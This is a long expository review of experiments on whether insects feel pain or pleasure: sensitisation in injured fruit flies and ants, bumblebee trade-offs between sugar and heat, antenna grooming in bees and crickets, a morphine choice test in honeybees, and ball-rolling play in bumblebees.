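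This loss of inhibition in the central nervous system is called central disinhibition. It could lower the temperature at which a fly jumps, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a fly jumps when the heat signal minus the inhibition is greater than 5, the signal is 10 at 42 °C and 8 at 38 °C, and the inhibition is 4. An intact fly jumps at 42 °C, because 10 − 4 = 6, but not at 38 °C, because 8 − 4 = 4. If the inhibition falls by 40%, to 2.4, the fly also jumps at 38 °C, because 8 − 2.4 = 5.6. The result at 42 °C also rises, to 7.6, so we might expect more jumping there too. Perhaps the flies were already jumping about as often as they could.

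The team tested this account by interfering with one step at a time.

| What the team changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Stopped the nociceptors from signalling to other neurons | The GABA neurons survived the injury. |
| Blocked caspases in the GABA neurons | The GABA neurons survived, and injured flies did not become oversensitive. |
| Reduced one acetylcholine receptor in the GABA neurons | The same |
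| Reduced *twist* in the GABA neurons | The same |
| Reduced GABA receptors on the nociceptors of uninjured flies | The flies jumped at 38 °C without any injury. |

Blocking caspases is especially informative because it changed neither the injury nor the heat sensors. Flies whose nociceptors couldn't signal also didn't jump at 38 °C, but they wouldn't have jumped at any temperature, so the main evidence from them is that their GABA neurons survived. Together with the result in uninjured flies, these experiments are strong evidence that losing inhibition causes the extra jumping.

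It is less clear what kills the neurons. Khuong and colleagues acknowledge that a fly missing one middle leg may use the other more, and that this extra activity, rather than signals from the wound, might kill the neurons. Silencing the nociceptors doesn't settle this, because the team silenced them in every leg.

The stump's sensory neurons withered over the first week, and stimulating the stump with electricity produced no response, so the flies were not reacting to soreness there. When the team stimulated the opposite leg, the escape signal reached the flight muscle 0.2 milliseconds sooner than in intact flies and lasted 0.2 milliseconds longer. These differences are tiny, but they show that the change had spread beyond the injured leg.

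### A replication, and a test in ants

*Astrocyte store-operated calcium entry is required for centrally mediated neuropathic pain* (Prokhorenko and Smyth, 2026) has since reproduced the main findings in a second laboratory. The researchers tested flies the day before a leg amputation, a day after and a week after. A comparison group received the anaesthetic but kept all their legs. The injured flies jumped more at 38 °C after a week, though not after a day, and they had lost GABA neurons. The experiments stopped at seven days, so the evidence that the effect lasts three weeks still comes from the original team.

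Prokhorenko and Smyth also found a role for astrocytes, star-shaped cells that support neurons. Calcium activity in the astrocytes of the nerve cord rose sharply on the fourth day after injury. Suppressing either of two proteins that let calcium into these cells saved the GABA neurons and prevented the oversensitivity. Forcing the calcium channel open made uninjured flies jump at 38 °C. However, suppressing the channel protein in uninjured flies slightly reduced their GABA and slightly increased their jumping, which doesn't fully fit the other results.

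Some of the injured flies rolled over or moved as if they were having a seizure, so losing GABA might make a fly's nervous system overexcitable in general. The jumping did depend on sensing heat, since injured flies whose nociceptors lacked the heat-sensitive channel TrpA1 did not jump. But an overexcitable nerve cord could turn a weak heat signal into a jump without making the heat feel any worse.

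*Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant* (Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes, 2026) adapted the test for black garden ants. The researchers amputated the end of one leg in 100 ants, burned it with a soldering iron in another 100, and only handled a third 100. Since ants don't jump, they measured how fast the ants walked and how much time they spent moving. Four days later, the ants with amputations sped up when the plate reached 36 °C, while the uninjured ants sped up at 38 °C.

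The ant results are weaker than the fly results, and Vorjans and colleagues call them "far from conclusive". One day after treatment, the uninjured, amputated and burned ants all began to spend more time moving at 38 °C. By the fourth day, the ants with amputations still began at 38 °C, but the uninjured ants began only at 40 °C. On this measure, the difference appeared because the uninjured ants had changed. Burned ants also began to spend more time moving at a lower temperature than uninjured ants, but they sped up only at a higher temperature. The burn may have been too severe for a fair test, since 30 of the burned ants had died by the fourth day, compared with 13 of the uninjured ants.

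### Is it chronic pain?

The closest human parallel is in the spinal cord. Neurons that release GABA or a similar messenger, glycine, help hold back weak signals in the dorsal horn, the part of the cord where many sensory nerves arrive. *Developing Modern Pain Therapies* connects these neurons with Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall's gate control theory, in which touch signals can inhibit pain signals. That could be why rubbing a sore place helps. Some of this inhibition may be lost in neuropathic pain, which results from nerve damage. Khuong and colleagues cite evidence that patients with neuropathic pain have less GABA in the central nervous system, and an experiment in which transplanted GABA neurons reversed oversensitivity to touch in mice with nerve injuries.

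Gabapentin, a common treatment for neuropathic pain, also seems to work in flies. Khuong, Hamoudi and colleagues (2019), in *Peripheral straightjacket (α2δ Ca2+ channel subunit) expression is required for neuropathic sensitization*, found that the oversensitivity requires the fly version of the protein that gabapentin acts on. They suggest that gabapentin and a related drug prevent the oversensitivity by preserving inhibition after the injury. This supports using flies to search for new medicines. But drugs that prevent the damage would work whether or not flies feel pain, so their effect doesn't show that flies feel it.

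*Drosophila pain sensitization and modulation unveiled by a novel pain model* (2023) reports a different kind of test, based on survival, which is an even less direct measure of feeling than jumping. Researchers gave flies' sensory neurons a receptor for capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, and then fed the flies capsaicin. Half the flies died within about a day, but with a moderate dose of gabapentin, half survived for 2.7 days. A lower dose had no effect, and a higher one was toxic.

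*The Calcium Channel α2δ1 Subunit*, a review of how gabapentin's target contributes to neuropathic pain, lists the main symptoms as spontaneous pain, hyperalgesia and allodynia. The injured flies showed only behaviour like allodynia. Someone with sciatica may be in pain while lying still, but the hot-plate test would not detect anything similar in a fly sitting quietly on a cool surface. So the experiment showed that the flies stayed oversensitive for weeks, not that they were in pain for weeks. "Chronic-pain-like state" is a fair description if it means long-lasting sensitisation after injury and leaves open whether the fly feels anything.

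Khuong and colleagues mostly write about "neuropathic sensitization" and a "neuropathic pain–like state", but they also call their study "the first description of long-lasting chronic pain in the fly". The University of Sydney's press release, *Thwack! Insects feel chronic pain after injury* (2019), went further, claiming that the study "proves for the first time that insects also experience chronic pain". In the same release, Greg Neely, who led the research, said that scientists call the sense that detects harmful stimuli "nociception" in nonhuman animals, and that he was using "pain" for simplicity.

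The New Daily's *Insects suffer chronic pain, just like humans* (2019) omits that qualification, and UPI (2019) told readers that insects "continue to experience pain" after an injury heals. Smithsonian magazine's *Study Finds Insects Can Experience Chronic Pain* described flies trying to leave a hot room, but the flies were jumping in a closed chamber three millimetres high. The idea that the injury had healed came from the press release, and it is misleading because the leg was gone and the sensory neurons in the stump were dying while the oversensitivity developed. The press release also quoted Neely as saying that injured flies try to protect themselves "for the rest of their lives", but the team tested them for only three weeks.

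### What the brain contributes

Disinhibition in the human spinal cord hurts because stronger signals reach the brain. If a fly feels anything, its brain is probably involved too, so a change in the nerve cord matters mainly for its effect on the brain. Birch's team left sensitisation off the list of eight criteria, so the fly's three weeks of jumping do not add to its score.

The fly's brain takes part in the jump. Khuong and colleagues found that stimulating a leg no longer triggered an escape after they removed the fly's head, so the response isn't a local reflex. This is relevant evidence, but the brain might only be relaying the signal.

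Jones, Sustar and colleagues (2025), in *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila*, give a good reason to take that possibility seriously. They made different kinds of sensory neuron respond to red light, then let flies walk around an arena in which two of the four quarters were lit. Of the touch, position and pain-related neurons they tested, only nociceptors in the abdomen produced both rapid escape and lasting avoidance. The flies kept avoiding those quarters for at least 30 seconds after the light went out. Headless flies kicked and groomed the abdomen when the same neurons were active, but never ran away.

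The team used connectomes to follow the signals into the brain. Almost half of the nociceptors' connections in the nerve cord went to neurons that ascend to the brain, compared with less than 30% for touch and position sensors. One group of ascending neurons connects to the giant fibres, large neurons that trigger take-off. Activating this group made flies jump but did not make them later avoid the place where it happened. Activating another group, which connects to brain areas involved in learning, produced lasting avoidance. Since the leg-injury experiments counted jumps, they don't show whether the injury also affects avoidance.

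Jones and colleagues conclude that flies meet several of the usual criteria for pain, because they have nociceptors, pathways from these to parts of the brain that integrate information, and sustained avoidance of harm. The eight criteria include pathways of this kind. The avoidance is less specific to pain than it may appear, because the flies avoided the light even more strongly when the team activated heat sensors in the antennae that normally respond to warmth of 30 to 35 °C. This result also means that 38 °C may not be neutral for a fly. An uninjured fly might walk away from that temperature if it could, and the injury may make it jump instead.

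In *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021) recount how the nineteenth-century physiologist Eduard Pflüger pulled the foot of a headless frog, saw it hide the foot under its belly and wrongly concluded that it was afraid. They argue that feeling requires a brain that predicts and monitors its own processing, and that the fly brain lacks the necessary connections. They accept that their model may be wrong, or that knowledge of the insect brain may be incomplete. If they are right, a fly would not feel even sensitisation that occurred in its brain. Evidence about the brain therefore matters most to people who think an insect brain might feel.

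There is some evidence of sensitisation in the brain, though it comes from larvae, whose sentience is even more disputed. Vorjans and colleagues describe an experiment in which ultraviolet light damaged the skin of fly larvae, which then rolled away from milder heat than usual. Disrupting a form of the TrpA1 channel found mainly in brain neurons abolished this oversensitivity but left the normal response to harmful heat intact. *A positive feedback loop between sensory and octopaminergic neurons underlies nociceptive plasticity* (Boivin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that larvae became more likely to roll after their nociceptors were activated repeatedly. At least part of that change was in the sensory neurons themselves.

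Insects can therefore become oversensitive through changes in the sensory neurons, the nerve cord or the brain, and the behaviour can look much the same in each case. It would help to know whether the adult fly's brain can turn the oversensitivity up or down, for example when the fly is hungry, but *Descending control of nociception in insects?* (2022) notes that it was unknown how such signals from the brain affect sensitisation in insects.

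A stronger test would give injured flies a choice. Researchers could check whether the flies give up food to avoid a 38 °C surface that intact flies tolerate, or whether they come to prefer a place where they have received a painkiller. Vorjans and colleagues recommend drug and place-preference tests as next steps for ants.

### Flies that stay alarmed after a threat

Flies can also remain in a changed state when nothing has injured them. In *Behavioral responses to a repetitive visual threat stimulus express a persistent state* (2015), Gibson, Gonzalez and colleagues repeatedly passed a dark paddle over flies in an enclosed arena, as if a predator were flying overhead. The flies ran faster, hopped and sometimes froze. More shadows produced stronger responses. Feeding flies left the food and took longer to return after more shadows.

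The team could reproduce this pattern with a leaky integrator, a quantity that rises with each shadow and drains away over time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the level rises by 1 with each shadow, loses a fifth of its value every second, and lets the fly return to its food once it drops below 0.5. After one shadow, the fly returns in 4 seconds. After five shadows a second apart, the level reaches about 3.4, and the fly stays away for 9 seconds.

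Thornquist, in a Harvard summary of the study, concludes that behaviour this persistent is clearly not a reflex. That seems right, but a very short program could produce the same persistence with a single number that rises and falls, so a lasting internal state is only weak evidence of felt fear.

The researchers looked for the same general features of emotion that Tee's team later looked for in worms. In Caltech's *Do Fruit Flies Have Emotions?*, David Anderson, whose laboratory ran the study, defines emotions as brain states that can exist without conscious feelings. Gibson said the work could not answer whether flies have feelings. Still, the fly fits the pattern better than the worm, whose response to shock did not increase smoothly with voltage.

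Later work suggests that a threat also changes how flies respond to other things they see. A research centre at the University of Tokyo reports that frightened flies ran from an object that calm flies ignored, and that researchers linked this to a chemical messenger in the brain (IRCN, 2023). A state that changes how flies respond to a new object is harder to explain as a stronger version of one reflex, although the flies might not feel it.

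The title of the leg-injury study refers to a "heightened state of vigilance", but the team did not test how injured flies respond to a threat they can see. Passing a shadow over injured flies would be a simple test of whether they are more vigilant in general. If they took longer than intact flies to return to food, the injury would have affected more than the circuit for escaping heat. If they returned just as quickly, the oversensitivity would look more like a local change in how the nerve cord processes signals from the body.

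## Bees and crickets that respond flexibly to heat

The fly experiments measured how readily injured flies try to escape heat, but the flies had no reason to stay. Researchers at Queen Mary University of London gave bumblebees a reason to stay by putting the sweetest food in heated feeders. Later experiments looked at how bees and crickets treat a part of the body that a hot probe has touched. In both sets of experiments the insects did more than jerk away, but how much more requires careful interpretation.

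### Sweet food on a hot feeder

In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) let one bee at a time into an arena with four feeders. Two always held a 40% sugar solution, and the other two held 10, 20, 30 or 40%, depending on the bee's group. Pink squares marked one type of feeder and yellow squares the other, and the team swapped the colours between bees.

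At first all the feeders were at room temperature. Each bee made five to ten trips from the nest before it stopped coming back. After a 45-minute break, the team heated the pads under the two 40% feeders to 55 °C and let the bee forage again. A bee now had to put up with heat to get the sweetest food, unless it was in the group where every feeder held 40% and the hot ones offered nothing extra.

The team tested 41 bees and used 32 in its main analysis. It left out nine that had shown no reliable preference for the sweeter feeders before the heating began, because a bee that has not learned where the better food is cannot weigh it against heat. In the equal-sugar group of ten bees, the heated feeders' share of feeds fell from 50% to 30%. In the other groups, the bees fed at the heated feeders more often when the cool ones held a weaker sugar solution.

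A fixed reflex to avoid heat would have kept the bees away from the hot feeders whatever the others contained. The bees did respond to the heat, since those given equal sugar at every feeder moved away from it. But even those bees took nearly a third of their feeds from a hot feeder, so the heat can't have been unbearable.

The bees also seem to have chosen from memory. A bee has to taste an unscented sugar solution to tell how strong it is, so if the bees had been choosing by taste, they would have kept landing at feeders and leaving without drinking. The bees did this 2.45 times on average on the first trip and 1.09 times on the last, as they increasingly used colour or position to choose before landing. A worm at a ring of fructose can sense the barrier and the odour while it chooses, but a bee approaching a feeder has to rely on what it has learned. This is part of why Brown and Birch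 consider bees' trade-offs better evidence of sentience than worms'.

A bee might still feel warm air as it approaches a hot feeder. In a separate experiment that removed this cue, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2026, *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees*) trained bees in the same way, with either 10% or 40% sugar in the alternative feeders, then tested them on feeders that were all cool and contained only water. Bees trained with a 40% alternative, which matched the sugar in the hot feeders, still avoided the colour that had been hot, and bees trained with a 10% alternative still preferred it.

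This is the right test, but it provides weak evidence. The team argues that the bees' preferences did not differ significantly from those they had shown with real sugar and heat. However, the published statistics suggest that very few bees took part, and in such a small sample even a large difference could fail to reach significance.

### Can a fixed penalty for heat explain the choices?

In *Motivational trade-offs as evidence for sentience in bees*, Jenny Read and Vivek Nityananda of Newcastle University re-analysed the feeder data and found no support for the original conclusions. They accept that bees choosing by colour must have some internal representation of the reward, but they dispute that the bees' response to heat depended on what else was available, an effect statisticians call an interaction.

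The distinction is easy to miss on a graph of the bees' choices. In the group with equal sugar, heating some of the 40% feeders lowered the odds of bees choosing them from 1:1 to 3:7, a factor of about 0.43. Suppose that in another, hypothetical group the alternative is so weak that bees choose the 40% feeders 95% of the time before heating, which is odds of 19:1. Multiplying those odds by the same 0.43 gives about 8:1, so the bees still choose the hot feeders 89% of the time. The hot feeders' share falls by 20 percentage points in the first group and only 6 in the second. A fixed bonus for sugar and a fixed penalty for heat would produce exactly this result, even though the bees seem to be tolerating the heat to get the sugar. An interaction would mean that the multiplier changed, with heat putting bees off more when there was good food elsewhere.

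Gibbons and colleagues reported such an interaction, with a P value of 0.039. In their reply to the critique, they corrected this to 0.033 because the article had given the result of a slightly different model. A P value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no effect, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05.

The two groups then disagreed about how the analysis should handle differences between bees. Read and Nityananda simplified the model so that bees could differ in their initial preference but all responded to heat in the same way. They found no significant interaction with all 41 bees, and one in the opposite direction with the smaller set, which disappeared when they removed a single bee. Gibbons and colleagues replied that bees differed enormously in how they responded to heat, and that a model allowing for this fits the data much better.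 In that model, the interaction remains significant when the same bee is removed (P = 0.041) and when the nine excluded bees are added back (P = 0.037).

Gibbons and colleagues have the better case for their model, because the assumption that every bee minds heat equally is implausible and the data contradict it. But all their P values are close to the usual significance threshold, and a result whose direction depends on the choice of model needs repeating with more bees. Read and Nityananda were not persuaded and published a second reply, *Revised models still do not show evidence for motivational trade-offs modulating nociception* (2026).

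Even if the interaction were well established, it would not show how the bee makes its choice. The bee has to learn what each colour predicts, and one prediction has to change how much another affects its choice. The bee might find the prospect of heat unpleasant during this process, but a simple program that learns from rewards and penalties can reproduce the bees' choices.

### Grooming a heated antenna

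Flexible protection of an injured part of the body is the sixth of the eight criteria. Entomologists had long cited its absence as evidence that insects feel no pain, mostly based on anecdotes. Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024) properly tested for such behavior in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*.

They held each of 82 bumblebees still with a sponge. They touched one antenna of 30 bees with a soldering iron at 65 °C for five seconds, touched 28 others with the same iron unheated, and left 24 untouched. They then filmed each bee for 25 minutes. Four people who did not know how the bees had been treated timed the grooming. The average times for the first two minutes, in seconds, were these:

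| Treatment | Touched antenna | Other antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Iron at 65 °C | 6.65 | 0.75 |
| Unheated iron | 1.19 | 0.55 |
| No iron | Not applicable | 0.57 (average of both antennae) |

If the heat had merely agitated the bees, they should have groomed both antennae more. The touch of the iron cannot explain the difference in those two minutes either, because the unheated iron had little effect. And a simple withdrawal reflex would not make a bee stroke its antenna with a leg after the iron was gone.

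However, the effect of heat was short-lived. Over the full 25 minutes, bees groomed the touched antenna for an average of 18 seconds and the other for 2 seconds, and heating the iron made no difference. The team tested nine time windows, some of them overlapping, and after correcting for multiple comparisons found an effect of heat only in the first two minutes. Gibbons and colleagues suggest that the harmful signal had died away by then. They had chosen a temperature that does bees no long-term damage, so the experiment couldn't show whether a bee would tend a lasting wound.

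### A stronger design with crickets

Manzi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets*, gave every cricket every treatment, so each could be compared with itself. This helps when individuals vary a lot, as the bees did. According to Smithsonian magazine, the team bought 40 male and 40 female crickets from a pet supplier. Each cricket received three treatments in random order: a five-second touch on one antenna with an iron at 65 °C, a touch on that antenna with an unheated iron, and handling alone. The team filmed the crickets for ten minutes after each treatment, and the people who scored the films did not know which treatment each cricket had received.

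The crickets were more than twice as likely to groom the touched antenna after the hot iron as after the cold one, and they groomed it for about four times as long as after handling alone. After the cold iron or handling alone, they tended to groom both antennae equally. Thomas White, one of the researchers, said that the crickets "weren't just agitated and flustered", and their focus on the touched antenna supports his claim.

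The extra grooming continued through the early part of the ten minutes. In Down To Earth's *370 billion crickets are farmed for food every year*, the researchers write that the crickets repeatedly returned to the affected place, much as people rub a burned hand. Returning to the antenna after doing something else is harder to explain as a single reflex that runs its course. Still, a signal that stays high for several minutes and triggers grooming whenever the cricket is doing nothing else could produce the same pattern.

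*Assessing antennal grooming as a flexible self-protective behaviour in two-spotted crickets*, a conference poster (Taylor, 2025), provides some evidence from a second species. Taylor used a probe at 70 °C and tested each cricket four times over two days. The crickets groomed a heated antenna in longer bouts. Females also groomed it more often, but males showed no clear difference in the number of bouts. Manzi and colleagues found no effect of sex in house crickets, so it is too early to say whether male and female crickets differ.

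### How flexible is the grooming?

This behaviour is treated as a marker partly because of evidence from humans. Touching a sore place reduces pain, and Gibbons and colleagues cite an experiment in which it did so even when the painful heat was an illusion. Rubbing can therefore act on the pain itself, and an animal might rub a burn for relief. But insects also groom to remove dust, pollen and mites. Heat could leave an antenna sending unusual signals, and the insect might respond with its ordinary cleaning routine.

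The bees' grooming could still be a reflex even though it requires a brain. In old experiments, frogs and dogs with severed spinal cords moved their legs roughly towards an irritated spot. Gibbons and colleagues point out that these movements were less precise than the bees' grooming, and that an antenna connects directly to the brain. This rules out a reflex confined to the nerve cord, but not one that passes through the brain, as a person's blink does when something touches the eye. In fruit flies, some neurons run from the antenna to the brain, and others descending from the brain make the fly groom its antennae when stimulated. A hot probe might activate a similar circuit in a bee.

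So far, "targeted" describes these results better than "flexible". Manzi and colleagues tested the crickets in calmer and more stressful surroundings, and the surroundings made no difference. This makes the finding more reliable, but it also means the crickets did not adjust their grooming to circumstances, which is what flexibility usually means. A local anaesthetic stopped octopuses from scraping at their skin, but nobody has yet reported the same test on a bee's or a cricket's heated antenna. It would also be useful to know whether an insect postpones its grooming when it has something more urgent to do.

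Gibbons and Sarlak (2020), in *Inhibition of pain or response to injury in invertebrates and vertebrates*, cite the praying mantis as an example of flexible grooming. When a mantis loses the foreleg it uses to clean itself, it uses the opposite leg instead, so they conclude that the behaviour is not a reflex. But the replacement leg's movement doesn't work, and an animal that keeps making a useless movement does not seem to be monitoring whether it helps.

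### Injured bees that did not choose morphine

The eighth criterion is whether an injured animal values a painkiller. Rats with arthritis will drink a painkiller that healthy rats leave alone, and lame chickens eat more food containing a painkiller than healthy chickens do. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* (Groening, Venini and Srinivasan, 2017) reports a similar test on bees.

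The researchers did two experiments with 540 honeybees in each. In one, they crimped a small metal clip around a hind leg of half the bees to give a constant pinch. In the other, they cut off the end of a middle leg on half the bees. They kept the bees in cages of five for four days, with one feeder of sugar solution and another of sugar solution with morphine. They expected bees in pain to shift towards the feeder with morphine.

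In both experiments, injured and uninjured bees alike took about 30% of their drink from the morphine feeder and 70% from the plain one. Bees with an amputated leg drank more morphine solution than intact bees (0.25 grams each compared with 0.20), but they also drank more in total (0.75 grams compared with 0.65). If the researchers had measured only the morphine, they might have reported that wounded bees medicate themselves. They think it more likely that fighting infection takes energy and makes an injured bee hungrier.

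This result is weak evidence against pain in bees. A bee in pain would choose more morphine only if the drug relieved the pain, the bee connected the relief with one of the feeders, and the relief outweighed the worse taste. Morphine is bitter, and the solution containing it was slightly less sweet. The bees' steady preference for plain sugar shows that they could tell the feeders apart, but not that they could link a feeder with relief that came later.

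It is also unclear how well morphine works on bees. Injected morphine makes honeybees less likely to sting when given an electric shock. The researchers based their dose on that work, but their bees drank the drug. According to *Descending control of nociception in insects?*, insects have no genes for opioid receptors, through which morphine relieves pain in mammals, so any effect on bees must have another mechanism.

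The clip may have been a poor test for a different reason. Groening and colleagues conclude that it was unlikely to be painful, since it affected neither drinking nor survival. Pinching an awake bee's leg provokes a strong defensive response, but these bees were unconscious from cold when they were clipped, and most behaved normally once they woke. Some pushed at the clip with another foot, and clips came off in 26 of the 49 cages of clipped bees, sometimes with part of the leg. The amputation was clearly more severe, since 12% of those bees died, compared with 5% of the intact ones.

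Another drug, gabapentin, might give a fairer test. *Cockroaches as an Emerging Invertebrate Model in Bioscience Research* reports that it changes how hissing cockroaches respond to heat. This shows only that the drug alters a response to harm, which is the fourth criterion. To meet the eighth, an injured cockroach would have to seek the drug out.

### Insects that feed or mate while badly injured

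Some insects behave as if severe injuries did not matter. Adamo (2019), in *Is it pain if it does not hurt?*, notes that adults of several species walk on damaged limbs and that some insects keep feeding while another animal eats them. Injured cockroaches and Mormon crickets will eat their own internal organs, even when they have enough food. In some species, the male lets the female eat him during mating.

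Gibbons and Sarlak reply that the situation may be suppressing the response to injury. Hunger makes chickens, cats and rats react less to harmful stimuli, and nobody concludes that those animals feel no pain. A male mantis eaten by the female during mating has more offspring, which are larger and survive better, so evolution could favour males that do not resist. Parasites can also suppress the response. A cockroach kicks and bites at a jewel wasp before the wasp stings it in the brain, but afterwards it can hardly start to move. Another wasp, whose young develop inside a caterpillar, numbs the caterpillar's body wall around their exit hole.

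This reply contains two ideas. One is that something has damped the harmful signal, as the wasp does in the caterpillar, so the animal may feel nothing at that moment even though it can feel pain at other times. The other, which Gibbons and Sarlak suggest when they compare the mantis with a mammal giving birth, is that the animal feels pain but carries on because something else matters more. The evolutionary benefit to the male mantis doesn't favour either idea, and it would be the same if mantises never felt anything.

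The reply works well where researchers have shown that suppression occurs, but less well as a general explanation, because it could be used to explain away any case of an insect ignoring an injury. Nobody has shown what would suppress pain in a cockroach that eats its own gut. The behaviour therefore remains some evidence against pain, or at least against pain that serves the same function in cockroaches as in mammals.

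The claim that insects do not favour an injured limb now looks weaker. Vorjans and colleagues burned a foot on each of 30 black garden ants and only handled 30 others. Twenty minutes after the ants came out of the anaesthetic, 43% of the burned ants limped, compared with 3% of the others. A day later, 20% of the burned ants were still limping, although the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. The limp could be mechanical, because a burned foot may not work properly. Even so, the old anecdotes were wrong to suggest that insects in general walk normally on an injured limb.

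Some behaviour that looks like misery can occur without a brain. Animals that have received inescapable shocks often stop trying to escape later ones. Psychologists call this learned helplessness and have used it as a model of depression. Insects show it too, but Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, point out that decapitated cockroaches and rats with severed spinal cords can enter the same state. Although they generally favour the view that insects may be conscious, they accept that learned helplessness alone is not evidence of consciousness. They add that antidepressants relieve the state in some intact insects, and they doubt that the drugs would work in an animal whose brain was disconnected.

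### Turning nociception up and down from the brain

In mammals, the brain can change how strongly the body responds to harm, which researchers call descending control. Regions in the midbrain and brainstem send signals down to the spinal cord that weaken or strengthen incoming signals from nociceptors. This lets an animal ignore a wound during a fight and look after it once the danger has passed.

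*Descending control of nociception in insects?* assembles the evidence that insect brains can also regulate responses to harmful stimuli. The clearest case is in fruit flies, which jump less in response to harmful heat when they are hungry. Headless flies still respond to the heat, but hunger no longer reduces their response, so the reduction seems to come from the brain. The reduction also requires neurons that run from the lower part of the brain to the nerve cord and release a chemical messenger called leucokinin. The jewel wasp stings cockroaches in the same part of the brain, which makes them harder to provoke into escaping. In fly larvae, other neurons run from the brain to the cells in the nerve cord that trigger rolling.

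This supports the idea that context can suppress an insect's response to injury. An insect that keeps feeding while being eaten could be doing what a hungry fly does on a hot plate, although nobody has tested this directly. The bumblebees' behaviour is also less surprising if the brain might dampen the response to heat when the food is good enough.

This flexibility is weaker evidence about whether insects feel pain. In people, some situations change reported pain without changing reflexes, and others do the reverse, so an experiment that measures only jumping cannot show which has changed. Anyone who treats top-down control of nociception as a sign of feeling would also have to count it as evidence of feeling in the worm, because hunger makes the worm's barrier-detecting neurons less sensitive.

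### Does an insect have a pain network?

Adamo accepts that insects' responses to harm are far more complex than reflexes and that context can inhibit them. Her main objection is about how the insect brain is built.

Adamo begins with experiments on patients who had electrodes inside their brains. Researchers gave them laser pulses that activated nociceptors and asked them to move as soon as they felt pain. They then estimated when the pain began by allowing for the time it takes to move. Parts of the brain that process harm, including the amygdala and the insula, were active more than 120 milliseconds before the earliest movement. Adamo infers that this early activity was not yet painful, and that the pain came a fraction of a second later, when a wider network combined the sensory and emotional sides of the signal with other information such as memory.

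Insects process harmful stimuli in two of the most complex parts of their brains: the mushroom bodies, which are important for learning and memory, and the central complex, which is important for navigation and the control of movement. Adamo argues that these areas work largely in parallel. A honeybee's mushroom bodies contain about 170,000 neurons but have only a few hundred output neurons, which limits what they can pass on. She reports no direct connections between the mushroom bodies and the fan-shaped body, the part of the central complex that flies need to escape from harm. Ants seem to find their way home by switching between remembered landmarks, which the mushroom bodies store, and cues from the sky, which the central complex handles. If insects also process harm separately in the two areas, they lack the step that turns nociception into pain in humans.

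Adamo doubts that different parts of the insect brain combine information about a harmful event. Descending control does not answer this objection, because it shows only that the brain can influence the nerve cord. The heated-feeder experiment is more relevant, because a bee that weighs remembered heat against remembered sugar has to combine the two somewhere and use the result to guide its flight. This requires some integration, but a bee could do it by adding up values within the mushroom bodies, without anything like the network in a human cortex.

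The human evidence is also limited. It shows which brain activity accompanies pain in people, but a smaller brain might produce a simpler pain with less. Adamo acknowledges that a modest experience of pain in insects is difficult to rule out. She thinks it unlikely because even a modest experience would require extra neurons, and she doubts that insects would gain enough from it, given that simple artificial circuits can produce useful behaviour without feeling. This reasoning holds only if feeling needs neurons beyond those an insect already uses to weigh one thing against another. If those neurons are enough, insects would not have saved any by evolving without feeling.

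Adamo also points to gaps in her own account. Both the mushroom bodies and the fan-shaped body connect strongly to the superior protocerebrum, whose function was poorly understood, and some output neurons of the mushroom bodies end in the same region where neurons leading to the fan-shaped body receive their inputs. She wrote in 2019, before researchers had published a complete connectome of the adult fly brain. They can now trace these pathways neuron by neuron and check how separate the two areas are. If the areas turn out to be well connected, her objection will be much weaker, although researchers would still need a theory of experience to determine how much integration pain requires.

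## Bees and flies that seem to play

Adamo's objection is about pain, but an insect whose brain cannot produce pain might still enjoy something. To look for enjoyment, researchers need experiments in which nothing harms the animal and it keeps doing something that brings no obvious benefit. The best-known example started by chance, after researchers had trained bumblebees to roll small balls for a reward. Between experiments, some balls lay in the tunnel to the bees' food. The bees had room to walk past, but they often climbed on the balls and rolled them.

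### Wooden balls beside the path

In *Do bumble bees play?* (2022), Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues followed this up with 45 marked bees from one colony. A clear path led from the nest to sugar solution and pollen. Nine loose wooden balls, each 15 millimetres across, lay on one side of the path, and nine balls stuck to the floor were on the other. The bees could enter for three hours a day over 18 days.

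The team counted a roll only if a bee approached the ball head-on, climbed on it and turned it along the floor for at least 0.4 seconds. The bees did this 910 times. The least active bee rolled a ball once and the most active 117 times.

To decide whether this was play, the team used five criteria that the ethologist Gordon Burghardt published in 2005:

1. The behaviour has no obvious immediate use. The balls never provided food, and no bee extended its tongue towards one or bit it, as bees do at flowers. The bees did not seem to be clearing a route either, since they rolled balls in all directions, including towards the path. The males made 16 attempts to mate, all of them with female bees.
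2. The animal does it voluntarily and for its own sake. The bees could have walked straight to the food. Before their first roll, they entered the two ball areas about equally often. Afterwards they entered the area with loose balls 1,467 times and the area with fixed balls 952 times.
3. It differs in form from useful behaviour. Bees do not rotate flowers to feed from them. They also get faster at handling flowers with experience, but they did not get faster at rolling balls.
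4. The animal repeats it, but not in a fixed pattern. A stressed bear in a cage may pace the same line with the same number of steps. The bees' rolls lasted anything from 0.4 to 31 seconds and covered between 2 and 601 millimetres.
5. It begins when the animal is not under stress. The bees had plenty of food, nobody handled them during the experiment, and they showed no signs of starvation or alarm.

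The evidence on stress is the least complete. Hunger and the smell of predators make rodents play less, but Galpayage Dona and colleagues did not test whether stress makes bees roll fewer balls. They also accept that the bees may have rolled balls because a laboratory nest offers so little stimulation. In that case, rolling might relieve something like boredom rather than add pleasure to an already comfortable life.

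### Is rolling a reward?

In another experiment, 42 female bees walked to their food through a chamber that the team switched between a blue one and a yellow one every 20 minutes. Half the bees found loose balls only in the blue chamber, and half only in the yellow one. After two days, each bee chose between the two chambers, both now empty. The bees favoured the colour that had been paired with the balls (P = 0.026), although they also had a clear general bias towards yellow.

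Researchers used the same kind of test to show that injured octopuses value an anaesthetic. Here it suggests that something about the chamber with balls was rewarding, but it doesn't show that the reward was rolling them. The other chamber was empty, so the bees may simply have liked having objects to inspect or climb on. The preference for loose balls in the first experiment makes this less likely. An easy way to check would be to repeat the colour test with fixed balls in the other chamber.

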